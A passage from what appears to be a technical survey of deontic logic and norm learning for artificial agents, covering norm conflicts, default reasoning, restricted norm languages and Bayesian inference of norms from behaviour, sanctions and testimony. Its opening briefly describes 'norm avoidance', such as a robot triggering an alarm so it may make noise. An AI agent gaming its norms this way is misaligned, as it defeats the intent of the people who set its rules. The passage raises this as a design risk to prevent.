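Exceptions can have their own exceptions. If a notice on the door says today's alarm is a test, Quiet applies again. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains agents under the supervision of advisors that weigh reasons for switching a norm off against reasons for reinstating it. Writing all these reasons by hand is laborious, so he also proposes an algorithm to extract them. He warns of what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms as some agents game their rewards. For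 example, a robot that must be silent unless the alarm is sounding could set off the alarm so that it is allowed to make noise. The logic doesn't rule this out, so the designer has to add a norm against false alarms or stop the agent from benefiting from exceptions it causes.

Lawyers traditionally set priorities by preferring the norm from the higher authority, the later norm, or the more specific one. Specificity does not settle whether Quiet or Closing takes priority, so someone has to decide. Neither condition is a special case of the other, because the reading room is open all day and closing time comes to every room.

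### Reasoning by default

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, can model conflicts between norms that nobody has ranked. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If the prerequisite holds, the agent may draw the conclusion as long as nothing contradicts the justification. An extension is everything the agent accepts after applying as many rules as it consistently can. With Quiet and Closing unranked, the librarian has two extensions at closing time, one requiring silence and the other an announcement. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, so it accepts neither obligation, while a credulous reasoner accepts anything that appears in at least one.

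Piazza and Sabatini chose the credulous approach for norms because they argue that a sceptical one would discard too many viable obligations. In their system, each step of a derivation carries a list of formulas that must follow from the premises and a list of formulas that must not. A derivation whose steps all pass these checks is a proof, and any other is a "paraproof". They show that the formulas with proofs are exactly the credulous conclusions. For the librarian, the system would prove "you must be silent" and "you must announce closing" separately, but not the two together. It would not determine which of the two the librarian should follow.

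In their version of Chisholm's case, a manager ought to review a budget. She ought to submit it if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she does not. They require every obligation to be consistent with the facts used to derive it. If she does not review the budget, the system proves that she ought not to submit it. It still proves, without using any facts, that she ought to review it. The combined obligation to review it and not submit it has only a paraproof, so the pragmatic oddity does not arise.

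The system can also separate violations from exceptions, which the ranking of worlds could not do. In an example from van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan, there ought to be no fence around your house. If there is one, it ought to be white, and if you have a dog, there ought to be a white fence. An owner without a dog who puts up a white fence violates the first rule and obeys the second. For a dog owner, the third rule defeats the first, so the white fence violates no rule. Someone who saw only the fence could not tell whether it was a violation or an exception.

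Default rules can cover facts as well as norms. In another of their examples, Mary is an adult, so by default she has a job, and people with jobs must file a tax form. When the agent learns that she is a university student, it withdraws the assumption that she has a job and no longer concludes that she must file the form. A robot could use the same kind of rule to assume that the person behind the library desk is a member of staff until it learns otherwise.

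Much of this depends on exceptions written by hand. To make a specific norm override a general one, Piazza and Sabatini compare the norms in pairs and add the specific norm's condition to the general norm as an exception. A library of 100 norms has 4,950 pairs. They block Ross's inference by listing "mail the letter or destroy it" as an unwanted conclusion. This removes that disjunction and anything weaker, but every other unwelcome disjunction needs its own entry. They leave explicit priorities to future work because, with priorities, a stronger norm that appears nowhere in a proof could defeat its conclusion. In the current system, adding a norm never destroys an extension, so only the norms used in a proof need to be checked.

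### Norms that change as people talk

A more practical system settles every conflict with a fixed policy. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a patient, Karli, who tells a software agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds that the agent may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The agent stores each statement with its context, the behaviour it covers, its status (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a time stamp. A norm is active when the situation logically implies its context. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether Karli would permit it.

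By default the agent assumes that an act is impermissible. The act becomes permissible if an active permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. The outcome depends on how the behaviours that the two norms cover are related, and sometimes on which norm came first:

| Behaviours covered | Which came first | Outcome where both norms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Permission is narrower, or covers the same | prohibition | permitted |
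| Permission is narrower, or covers the same | permission | forbidden |
| Prohibition is narrower | either | forbidden |
| They overlap only in part | either | forbidden |

A permission overrides a prohibition only if it is newer and covers no more than the prohibition does. This bias towards prohibition is sensible for medical records, where wrongly withholding a fact usually does less harm than wrongly disclosing one. Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. This follows partly from how they define impermissibility, since the agent counts an act as impermissible exactly when it cannot show that the act is permissible.

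The second row is open to doubt. If Karli tells the agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later says "Do not share my medical records", the agent stops telling the children. She may have changed her mind, or forgotten the earlier instruction. Lawyers have the opposite maxim for statutes, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. In the library, announcing closing time is a way of speaking, so if the rule of silence were newer than the rule about announcements, this system would keep the librarian quiet at closing time.

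The time stamps raise a bigger problem for a learner. They record when the agent stored each norm. For Karli's instructions, that is also when she gave them, but someone learning a library's norms encounters them in an arbitrary order. Suppose a robot reads a desk sign saying that water bottles are welcome, and a week later infers that the library forbids drinks. The policy of favouring newer norms would cancel the permission to drink water, even though the ban is newer only to the robot. A learner should either find out when the community adopted each norm or ignore recency.

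Olson and colleagues tested the system in a chat program, SocialBot, on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering the different kinds of conflict, and it answered all of them correctly. In one, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, and many people in Plato's position might have meant the permission to include Socrates. The test is good evidence that the program follows its policy, but it does not show that the policy matches what people mean. It also covered only one kind of act, sharing preferences, and one person's norms at a time.

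The system treats obligations as permissions. "You must share my health conditions with my children" makes sharing permissible but gives the agent no reason to share, so the agent would not notice that it had failed in a duty. An earlier calculus by the same researchers, presented in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), used propositional logic and possible worlds, and made no default assumption about unmentioned acts. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) made inferring one person's norms from their statements the first stage of a longer process that then estimates the norms of a whole population.

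### What nobody has forbidden

An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm permits it. Von Wright drew this distinction in 1963. (The "strong permission" discussed under free choice, which covers every way of performing an act, is a different concept.) The operator P in SDL expresses weak permission, so SDL cannot express strong permission.

A legislator with a complete list of norms can establish that an action is weakly permitted by checking that nothing on the list prohibits it, but a learner's list is incomplete. If a robot has spent one afternoon in a library and seen nobody eat, eating is weakly permitted according to its list, although it has learned almost nothing about eating there. When it discovers a ban on food, that permission disappears. A strong permission, such as the one on the sign about water bottles, remains in force and conflicts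 with a ban on drinks, so the robot has to decide which prevails.

Olson and colleagues let the designer choose between two defaults. Under permissive closure, an act is permissible unless the agent can show that it is impermissible, which amounts to weak permission. Under prohibitive closure, an act is impermissible unless the agent can show that it is permissible. They recommend permissive closure for simple acts like walking and sitting, and prohibitive closure for sensitive ones like sharing personal information.

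The photograph experiments give a rough idea of how often permissive closure would lead to errors. A newcomer who assumed that every action imported from another scene was allowed would have been wrong about a third of the time overall, and more than half the time in the library. Prohibitive closure would have been wrong in the other two thirds of cases, though many of those errors would have had only minor consequences, such as not sitting down when it was allowed.

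It seems better to keep "unknown" as a separate answer, so that the agent can ask someone or watch for longer when a mistake would be serious. Piazza and Sabatini allow for this, since their normative systems can contain acts that no norm explicitly requires, permits or prohibits. They also adopt Makinson and van der Torre's way of deriving new permissions, in which an act is permitted if forbidding it would make an explicit permission impossible to use. A robot permitted to use the reading-room printer could infer that it may make the noise of printing, without assuming that it may make any other noise.

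### What the reasoning costs

The logics differ in how they treat the unranked conflict between Quiet and Closing, and in where their computing time goes:

| Logic | Quiet against Closing, with no ranking of the norms | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | the two norms leave the answer open | the number of possible worlds |
| Input/output with constraints | two largest consistent sets of norms | the number of such sets |
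| Piazza and Sabatini | either obligation, but not both together | finding a proof and checking its conditions |
| Olson and colleagues | silence, unless Closing is newer | working out which descriptions imply which |

An explicit ranking doubles in size with each added basic sentence, so twenty basic sentences produce 2^20 worlds, more than a million. A program can avoid listing them all, but it still has to solve problems at least as hard as testing whether a propositional formula can be true, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

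The simple version of input/output logic runs one such test for each norm and another for the final question. Constraints add computation, because 20 separate pairs of conflicting norms can produce 2^20 largest consistent sets. The number of extensions in default logic can grow in the same way. In Reiter's version, deciding whether any extension contains a given conclusion is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe to be harder still. Piazza and Sabatini describe their framework as computationally more efficient than modal deontic logic and input/output logic, but the main results they list concern completeness and the structure of proofs, not running time.

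Olson and colleagues give no bound on running time. With 100 permissions and 100 prohibitions, their rules need at most 10,000 comparisons to decide about one act, a small number for a computer. But each comparison requires working out whether one description implies another given the agent's background knowledge (whether a prescription is a medical record, for instance). Their language is a form of predicate logic, in which no procedure can decide every such implication.

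Simpler norms take much less computation. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion in propositional defeasible logic in time proportional to the size of the rule set. In this logic, conditions and conclusions are basic sentences or their negations, and the designer supplies the priorities. The library's three norms are simple enough to write in a language of this kind.

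## Norm languages small enough to learn

A learner needs a simple language even more than a reasoner does, because it has to start from a list of candidate norms, and in a full deontic logic that list is infinite. If Oq is a formula of SDL, then so are O¬q, O(q ∧ r), OOq and so on. Banning nested operators and counting equivalent formulas only once makes the list finite, but five basic sentences still give 2^32, or more than four billion, possible obligations.

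There are far more possible sets of norms than individual norms, because k candidate norms form 2^k sets. The photograph experiment had 14 yes-or-no norms for each scene, which gave 16,384 sets. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave simulated agents 68 candidate norms, which form about 3 × 10^20 sets.

Designers therefore restrict what a norm can look like. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) allow only obligations and prohibitions in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which describes a method they first presented in 2013. Each norm has a task as its context and a task or a state as its content, such as a ban on being in London while travelling. Their learner starts with every obligation the language can express and deletes those the observed agents do not meet. The starting set is finite because the language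 has finitely many predicates and constants, but they warn that it is "potentially very large".

### A norm as a test on a history

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm as a function ν that takes an agent's history (its sequence of states and actions so far) and returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. NormGym's function w used the opposite convention and evaluated a single step. Checking a deadline requires the whole history, because the fact that a borrower has a book today doesn't show whether it is late.

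If two norms give the same label to every possible history, an observer cannot tell them apart, however much behaviour it sees. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a traveller from a to d can go only through b or through c. A ban on going to b after a then has the same effect as an obligation to go to c after a.

The definition also cannot express permissions. Nobody can violate a permission, so a permission would label every history 0, the same as having no norm.

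### Four restricted languages

Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as an operator (O, F or P), a context, and an action or state. They group norms with the same operator and context into a "norm frame". One frame, for example, contains 14 permissions for the library, and a hypothesis about it is a string of 14 ones and zeros. This lets the learner represent connections between actions, such as that a library that forbids talking probably forbids yelling. But permissions and prohibitions belong to separate frames, and the definitions allow a learner to become confident that talking is both permitted and forbidden.

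Olson and colleagues avoid that problem in their work on what a whole population believes. Their norms have four parts: the agents who hold the norm, the behaviour, the context and the status, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The learner chooses exactly one status for each behaviour and context. If a librarian says "You don't have to sign in", the learner can rule out "obligatory" without choosing between the other two. But it considers each behaviour separately, so it misses the connection between talking and yelling. The agents are the people who hold the norm, not the people it binds, so a rule that applies only to readers must mention them in its context.

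Cranefield and colleagues treat the environment as a graph. Each node is a state, and an agent's behaviour is a path from node to node. Their language is a small part of temporal logic, with six forms:

| Norm | When a path violates it |
|---|---|
| eventually(n) | at its end, if it never reached n |
| never(n) | each time it reaches n |
| next(c, n) | each time it goes from c to a node other than n |
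| not next(c, n) | each time it goes from c to n |
| eventually(c, n) | at its end, if it visited c and did not reach n afterwards |
| never(c, n) | each time it reaches n after first visiting c |

Norms with "eventually" or "never" can be conditional or unconditional, while norms with "next" always need a condition. The graph in the experiments had 35 nodes, which allows 70 unconditional norms, up to 2,450 conditional norms with "eventually" or "never", and two "next" norms for each link in the graph. A program can easily go through all of these norms one by one, but not through every possible set of them.

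In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, agents pick apples and clean a river under two kinds of norms. A prohibition is a maintenance norm, which agents must respect at all times. It consists of a set of actions and a forbidden effect, and an agent violates it by taking one of those actions and producing that effect. For example, an agent must not move onto a square with apples in someone else's territory.

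An obligation is an achievement norm with a trigger, a goal and a deadline of τ steps. Once the trigger holds, the goal must hold at some point within the next τ steps, or the agent has violated the norm. (The paper's formula has an index that runs past the end of the history, so this wording follows the paper's examples.) In one example, an agent in the cleaner role must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted.

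Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that the division between obligations and prohibitions is for convenience. If an obligation's trigger always holds and its deadline is one step, its goal must hold at every step, which amounts to prohibiting the goal's absence.

### Three library norms in each language

Suppose a library has three norms: do not talk in the reading room (Silence), return a book within 14 days (Return), and if you must talk, whisper (Whisper). Here Whisper is a contrary-to-duty norm, so someone who whispers has still broken Silence. The same wording could instead express a permission to whisper when necessary.

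| Language | Silence | Return | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues | F; in the reading room; talking | only if "returning within 14 days" is a single action | O; talking in the reading room; whispering |
| Olson and colleagues | staff; talking; in the reading room; impermissible | only if "returning within 14 days" is a single behaviour | staff; whispering; talking in the reading room; obligatory |
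| Cranefield and colleagues | never(start talking) | eventually(borrowed, returned), which has no deadline | next(start talking, whisper) |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | action: talk; effect: speech in the reading room | trigger: borrowing; goal: book returned; deadline: 14 days | action: talk; effect: loud speech in the reading room |

The return norm is the hardest to write. If "returning within 14 days" is a single action, the number is only part of its name, so a learner cannot tell that it resembles "returning within 21 days". The formula eventually(borrowed, returned) is too weak, because a borrower who keeps a book for twenty years violates it only when the path ends. A designer can fix this by giving the graph a separate node for each day the book is out and writing the norm as never(out on day 15). The learner could then find the deadline by comparing that norm with never(out on day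 22), but each added day makes the graph larger.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's format, the number of violations depends on the trigger. If the trigger is the act of borrowing, a late book produces one violation. If it is the state of having the book out, every day starts a new 14-day period, and each further day of lateness adds a violation. The second version suits a library that charges fines by the day.

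### What the small languages lose

Every language in the table can express Whisper. Such norms were redundant or contradictory in SDL, but Whisper avoids both problems when each norm is a separate test and the agent counts violations. A silent reader violates nothing, someone who whispers violates Silence, and someone who talks aloud violates both norms. An agent that is going to talk therefore still has a reason to whisper.

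The same count works for Chisholm's case. Jones violates no norm if he tells his neighbours he is coming and goes, one if he either stays at home and tells them nothing or goes unannounced, and two if he says he is coming but stays at home. These counts match the earlier ranking of worlds, including the tie that the norms left open. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents subtract a penalty for each violation. More recently, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, defined the agent's problem as minimising weighted norm violations.

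The small languages lose the connection between a contrary-to-duty norm and the norm that someone has violated. Suppose a library's rule about fines has "the book is overdue" as its trigger and "the fine is paid" as its goal. If a fire closed the library on the due date, this rule would still require the fine, because the book would be overdue. The trigger can't be "overdue without an excuse", because it can mention only facts about the world, and whether a borrower is excused depends on the norms. The designer would have to write the closure into both the rule about returning books and the rule about fines.

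A model of how people choose can also leave out contrary-to-duty behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues assume that an agent either follows the norms and chooses among plans that violate none of them, or ignores the norms and chooses among all its plans. Neither case describes a reader who decides to break Silence but keeps her voice down because of Whisper.

Exceptions are possible in principle, but they multiply the candidate norms a learner must consider. Piazza and Sabatini can write a rule against killing the dog Fido alongside a rule that you ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's language, a designer would have to add "and Fido is not attacking anyone" to the prohibition. A learner that doesn't know which exceptions apply needs a separate candidate for each combination, so ten possible exceptions turn one norm into 1,024 candidates. None of the four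 languages can rank norms, so none can express that announcing closing time takes priority over silence.

| | Sarathy and colleagues | Olson and colleagues | Cranefield and colleagues | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in a context | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline | no | no | only if the graph counts days | yes |
| Contrary-to-duty norm | as an ordinary condition | as an ordinary condition | as an ordinary condition | as an ordinary condition |
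| Exception | by narrowing the context | by narrowing the context | by splitting nodes | by adding conditions |
| Priority between norms | no | no | no | no |
| Strong permission | yes | yes | no | no |

The last row matters when a learner sees the sign permitting water bottles. The two languages that define norms through violations can't represent that permission, so a learner using either one would have no record of it when later inferring a ban on drinks.

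Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest getting around these limits by writing norms in ordinary English and using a language model to check whether a history complies. "If you must talk, whisper, unless the alarm is sounding" would then need no special notation. But there would again be endlessly many candidate norms, so they also suggest using a language model to estimate which norms are probable in the first place.

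### Where the uncertainty attaches

Sarathy and colleagues give each norm an interval. Its centre is the learner's best estimate, and it is wider when the learner has less evidence. In their library example, "talking is obligatory" has the interval [0, 0.3] and "talking is forbidden" has [0.3, 0.6], so the estimates are 0.15 and 0.45. They describe the second interval as wider, but both have a width of 0.3, which by their account means the learner has equally good evidence about each norm.

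A single probability of 0.45 would not show whether the learner had seen nothing or had seen a hundred people divided almost evenly. But a single number is much simpler to compute with, and most Bayesian learners use one per norm, though its meaning varies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use the probability that agents will comply with the norm at or above a set rate. This is closer to a descriptive norm than an injunctive one, so "do not ride a horse in the reading room" would score very highly in a library where nobody has considered riding one. Cranefield and colleagues instead compute the odds of each norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms. Several norms can have high odds at once, because each is compared with that hypothesis and not with the other norms.

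Separate numbers cannot capture how one norm makes another unnecessary as an explanation. Suppose a newcomer gives a ban on talking and a ban on phone calls a probability of 0.2 each, independently. For an hour nobody makes a call, which is certain if either ban exists and has a probability of 0.1 if neither does. By Bayes' rule, the four possible sets of norms now have these probabilities:

| Norms in force | Before | After the quiet hour |
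|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| only the ban on talking | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| only the ban on calls | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| both | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probability of a ban on calls has risen from 0.2 to 0.47. Then the newcomer finds a "No talking" sign. A ban on talking is enough to explain the quiet hour, so the probability of a separate ban on calls should fall back to 0.2. It does if the learner keeps a distribution over whole sets of norms. A learner that stored only a separate probability for each ban would leave it at 0.47.

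Statisticians call this explaining away. A distribution over sets is the most accurate of the three options. A computer can store one for 14 norms but not for 68, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan update each norm as though it were the only one. Their learner often adopted overlapping norms, and they think this approximation was probably the reason.

### Probability inside deontic logic

Some logicians have kept the full language and added probabilities to it. *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms* (de Wit, Doder and Meyer, 2023) takes up the library example from Sarathy and colleagues. It expresses "the probability that one is obliged to be quiet is at least 0.9" as w(Oq) ≥ 0.9. In its semantics, each state has a probability and a complete model of SDL. The probability of Oq is the total probability of the states whose models make Oq true. In the paper's example, four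 states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and quiet is obligatory in all but the last, so the probability of Oq is 0.9.

This is a distribution over whole systems of norms, so the probabilities it assigns must be consistent with one another. Since no model of SDL makes quiet both obligatory and forbidden, w(Oq) ≥ 0.9 implies w(Fq) ≤ 0.1. Sarathy and colleagues' separate intervals do not guarantee this. (The paper's printed definition of "permitted" excludes whatever is obligatory, which contradicts its own axiom D. Defining Pq as ¬Fq, as SDL does, removes the contradiction.) A richer version of the logic covers one agent's uncertainty about another's uncertainty, such as how sure a visitor is that the librarian is sure of a rule. Deciding whether a formula of the simpler version can be true is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than in deontic logic without probabilities.

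The logic is useful for checking beliefs about norms, but its formulas would make a poor list of candidates for a learner. By inheritance, "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" is at least as probable as "you ought to mail it", and an obligation to do something logically unavoidable has a probability of 1. A learner that looked for the most probable obligations would therefore choose the least informative ones. Restricted languages reduce this problem by excluding most weak formulas, but some remain. For example, a duty to clean the river once pollution reaches 30% implies a duty to clean it once pollution reaches 40%.

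*Defeasible Probabilistic Dyadic Deontic Logic* extends the approach to conditional obligations and exceptions. Other work treats the norms as certain. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026), for example, assigns probabilities to the outcomes of actions instead. Under its account, an agent ought to take the available action with the highest expected value.

*A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework* (Riveret, Oren and Sartor, 2020) applies probability to the facts that trigger a norm. In its example, vehicles may not enter a park unless there is an emergency, and sensors suggest that a vehicle has entered and that there may be an emergency. If these have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which could help someone decide whether to send an officer. The framework's language includes exceptions, priorities and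 contrary-to-duty obligations, which the small languages handle badly or not at all. It can include them because someone has already supplied the norms, so the framework doesn't have to learn them.

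## What observed behaviour reveals about a norm

Once a language defines the candidate norms, a learner must work out which ones a community holds, mainly from what people do. The obvious method is to count how many people perform an action. If nobody does, the action is probably forbidden, and if everybody does, it is probably obligatory.

A learner that infers norms only from how often people do something can infer the wrong ones, even in a setting as simple as a library. Suppose that in a week, nobody in the reading room sings, juggles, moves a bookcase or walks through the wall, and that the library forbids only singing. Nobody wants to juggle there, moving a bookcase takes more effort than it is worth, and walking through the wall is impossible. The learner would find that all four acts have a frequency of zero and infer four bans. It would also infer a duty to use the front door, since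 everyone uses it, although they do so only because the building has no other door.

Behaviour reveals more about a norm when it differs from what people would do out of self-interest. A man reading alone has nobody to talk to, so no norm is needed to explain his silence. If five friends sit round a table for an hour without speaking, a rule of silence is a good explanation.

### Solitary readers and groups of friends

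The earlier calculation used the same likelihood ratio, 1.5, for every silent visitor. Suppose the learner now distinguishes readers who come alone from groups of friends and treats each group as one observation.

| | Talks if there is no norm | Talks if talking is forbidden | Likelihood ratio if silent | Likelihood ratio if talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary reader | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04 | 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 |
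| Group of friends | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.95/0.4 ≈ 2.4 | 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.08 |

Twenty silent readers and five silent groups then give these ratios:

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{20}\approx 2.3 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^{5}\approx 76$$

If the learner starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that talking is forbidden, the twenty readers alone raise it to 36% and the five groups alone raise it to 95%. Matching the five groups would take about 105 solitary readers. Violations by groups also carry more weight. One group that talks offsets the evidence from about three silent groups.

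This result depends mostly on the figure of 0.6, the probability that friends would talk if there were no norm. The learner can't get that figure by watching the reading room, where a norm may already be keeping people quiet. If the friends had come to revise and would have talked with a probability of only 0.2, the five silent groups would give a ratio of 2.4, hardly more than the ratio from the twenty solitary readers. If there were an exam the next morning, it would affect all five groups, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. A learner could estimate the probability of talking without a norm by watching the same friends in a café, or from general knowledge of what people like to do. If it can do neither, it should treat the strength of the evidence from their silence as unknown.

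### What each kind of evidence can separate

Suppose a visitors' book lies open by the library door, with a porter sitting next to it. Signing it could be obligatory, optional or impermissible, and a learner could come across five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Example | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | visitors sign | signing is not impermissible | whether it is obligatory or optional, unless signing is a nuisance |
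| Violation | a visitor walks past without signing | signing is not obligatory | whether she broke a rule |
| Sanction | the porter calls her back | signing is obligatory | whether the porter is enforcing a norm or a personal wish |
| Absence of sanction | the porter sees her and does nothing | signing is not obligatory | whether he would have reacted to a violation |
| Testimony | "You can sign if you like" | any of the three statuses | whether the speaker is honest and well informed |

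The learner sees only acts and reactions, so "compliance" and "violation" here mean behaviour that a candidate norm would require or rule out. A visitor who doesn't sign looks the same whether she is breaking a rule or is allowed not to sign. The porter's reaction can help the learner tell which.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the porter calls back a visitor who has not signed if signing is obligatory, and a 0.01 probability if it is not. Calling one visitor back then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the obligation. Each unsigned visitor he lets pass has a ratio of 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. Ten of them have a combined ratio of about 1/32, which roughly cancels the evidence from the one he called back. If he was on the phone and did not notice those ten visitors, letting them pass is no evidence either way.

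The 0.01 allows for people who object for reasons of their own. Cranefield and colleagues use "sanction" for a response to the breach of a norm and "punishment" for a response to the breach of someone's personal values. An observer can't tell the two apart, so their model gives every step a small probability of drawing a punishment even when no norm exists. In a real library, the learner should also notice who is objecting, because twenty glares from one man who hates perfume are much weaker evidence of a norm than one glare each from twenty people.

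Permission is the hardest status to learn by watching, because an optional act produces no regular pattern and nobody reacts when someone does it or leaves it out. The learner can rule out an obligation only by seeing people omit the act in front of someone who would object to a violation, and can rule out a prohibition only by seeing people do it under the same conditions. Many permitted acts are too rare for the learner to gather this evidence. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) describes permissions as exceptions to a general rule, and gives the example of a student who may run out of a lecture theatre if there is a fire. A learner could attend lectures for years without seeing anyone do this.

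Not seeing an act cannot count as evidence that it is permitted. Suppose one visitor in 50 would bring a drink into the reading room if drinks were allowed, and one in 500 if they were not. Each visitor without a drink is slightly more probable under a ban, so a hundred of them multiply the odds of a ban by about six. Even if drinks were allowed, a hundred visitors in a row would come without one about 13% of the time, and a learner could wrongly infer a ban. One sign saying that water bottles are welcome would prevent this error, but a learner that relies on testimony needs a way to combine conflicting reports.

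### Starting from sanctions

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, built a learner that waits for someone to object. Their simulated agents walk round a park, eat, and sometimes drop litter. A few of them yell at litterers or shake their heads. The learner can recognise these reactions as sanctions but does not know what provoked them, so it takes five steps:

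1. Record what the agents within sight do.
2. When one agent sanctions another, extract the last few events involving those two.
3. Remove acts that are very common in the whole record, such as walking.
4. Keep as candidate norms the remaining acts, and sequences of acts, that appear in a large enough share of the extracts.
5. Ask a nearby agent about the candidates one at a time, and adopt those that it confirms.

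In the paper's worked example, the learner has extracts from ten sanctions. Littering appears in all ten, but so does eating, because the agents eat before they litter. Even if the learner keeps only what appears in every extract, it still has three candidate norms: a ban on eating, a ban on littering, and a ban on eating and then littering.

The simulation had 100 agents, of whom 46 littered and 4 punished littering. One learner found seven candidate norms with a threshold of 25% and three with a threshold of 50%, including a ban on littering. At 100%, the only candidate left was a ban on eating. The learner can correct this error by asking another agent, so the method relies heavily on testimony, although it is supposed to rely on sanctions.

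The learner goes wrong partly because it measures the proportion of sanctions that follow eating instead of the proportion of eaters who are sanctioned. Suppose 100 agents eat, 20 of them then litter, and the punishers catch 10 of those 20. Eating and littering both precede every sanction, but half of the litterers are sanctioned, compared with a tenth of the eaters. The method ignores the 80 agents who ate without littering and were not sanctioned, even though they are the evidence that eating is allowed.

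To learn an obligation from sanctions, the learner also needs to observe people who were not sanctioned, because the sanction responds to something the person failed to do. Suppose a waiter shouts at a diner who has ordered, eaten, paid and left. None of those actions explains the shouting. The learner has to compare this diner with others who left without being shouted at, and notice that the others also tipped.

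When punishers who objected to eating were replaced by punishers who objected to littering, all the agents eventually learned the new norm. Agents that moved between several parks did better if they remembered each park's norms. On average, about 80% of those that remembered had identified the local norm, compared with about 50% of those that did not.

The method starts from observed sanctions, so it fails where people comply and a newcomer sees none. An agent that already knows the norm can also lose it, because it periodically checks its norms and deletes those for which it finds no recent sanctions. If everyone stopped littering, for example, the agent could delete the rule against it.

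Savarimuthu and colleagues mention two further difficulties. A speeding fine may arrive days after the offence, too late for the learner to connect the two, and a rogue agent may punish acts at random. They expect the final step to solve the second problem, since a punisher can explain the reason when asked. That works only if the punisher is honest and can tell a norm from a personal dislike.

### Starting from the plans people avoid

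Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method of 2013 for communities where people comply. It compares what someone did with what they could have done instead, and needs no sanctions. The learner is assumed to know the plans available to everyone, such as all the routes through a building. It then works as follows:

1. Match the observed actions against the known plans to find the person's goal, much as a parser finds the structure of a sentence from a grammar.
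2. Generate every other plan that starts in the same situation and reaches the same goal.
3. Keep as possible obligations only what occurs in every observed pursuit of that goal.
4. Add as possible prohibitions whatever occurs in an alternative plan but not in the observed one.
5. Delete any prohibition on something that an observed person has done while pursuing that goal.

Suppose visitors can walk from the library's front door to the printer through either the reading room or a corridor, and thirty in a row take the corridor. Even though nobody has ever objected to anything, the learner will list as possible norms a ban on crossing the reading room on the way to the printer and a duty to use the corridor. Once a visitor cuts through the reading room, the learner will remove both norms from its lists, even if that visitor was breaking a rule.

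To handle violations, Oren and Meneguzzi added an extension that counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps those whose ratio of for to against exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the extension could keep the ban on crossing the reading room if thirty visitors took the corridor and no more than five broke the ban. The printed algorithm never increases the count against an obligation, presumably by mistake, so a single compliant run is enough for it to suggest one. Cranefield and colleagues, including Oren and Meneguzzi, later wrote that the extension needs a prohibitive amount of memory.

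There is little evidence that the method works. In an unpublished test, simulated drivers travelled through a road network under norms such as a ban on left turns or a duty to pass through a certain place. When every driver complied, the learner identified the prohibited and obligatory states and tasks, but it also produced many false obligations when it had only a few journeys to learn from. Oren and Meneguzzi give no error rates. The version they tested was also simpler than the one they published, because it ignored the context of a norm.

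Its main weakness, which also makes counting unreliable, is that people may avoid an option for reasons other than a norm. The corridor may be the shorter route, or the reading room may be too crowded. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost and usefulness can lead their algorithms to infer false norms, as can people getting in one another's way or having no alternative. They assume that everyone knows the natural rewards, such as which roads are full of potholes, but neither algorithm uses that knowledge. A rejected alternative therefore counts the same whether, without a norm, people would have chosen it most of the time or almost never. In the reading room, the extension would count twenty solitary readers as four times as much evidence as five groups of friends, although the groups are far more informative.

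A real ban can also lead the learner to infer a false one. If two squares on a grid are forbidden and they are the only way to reach a third, nobody will visit the third, and the learner will infer that it is forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless, since an agent that complies with the real bans could not get there anyway. The false ban would matter if the community lifted one of the real ones.

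According to Cranefield and colleagues, methods of both kinds work when people nearly always violate norms or nearly always comply, but do poorly when violation and compliance are both common. Most libraries probably fall between these extremes. Their own Bayesian method uses plans to estimate what people would do without a norm and sanctions to identify violations.

### How people tell norms from desires

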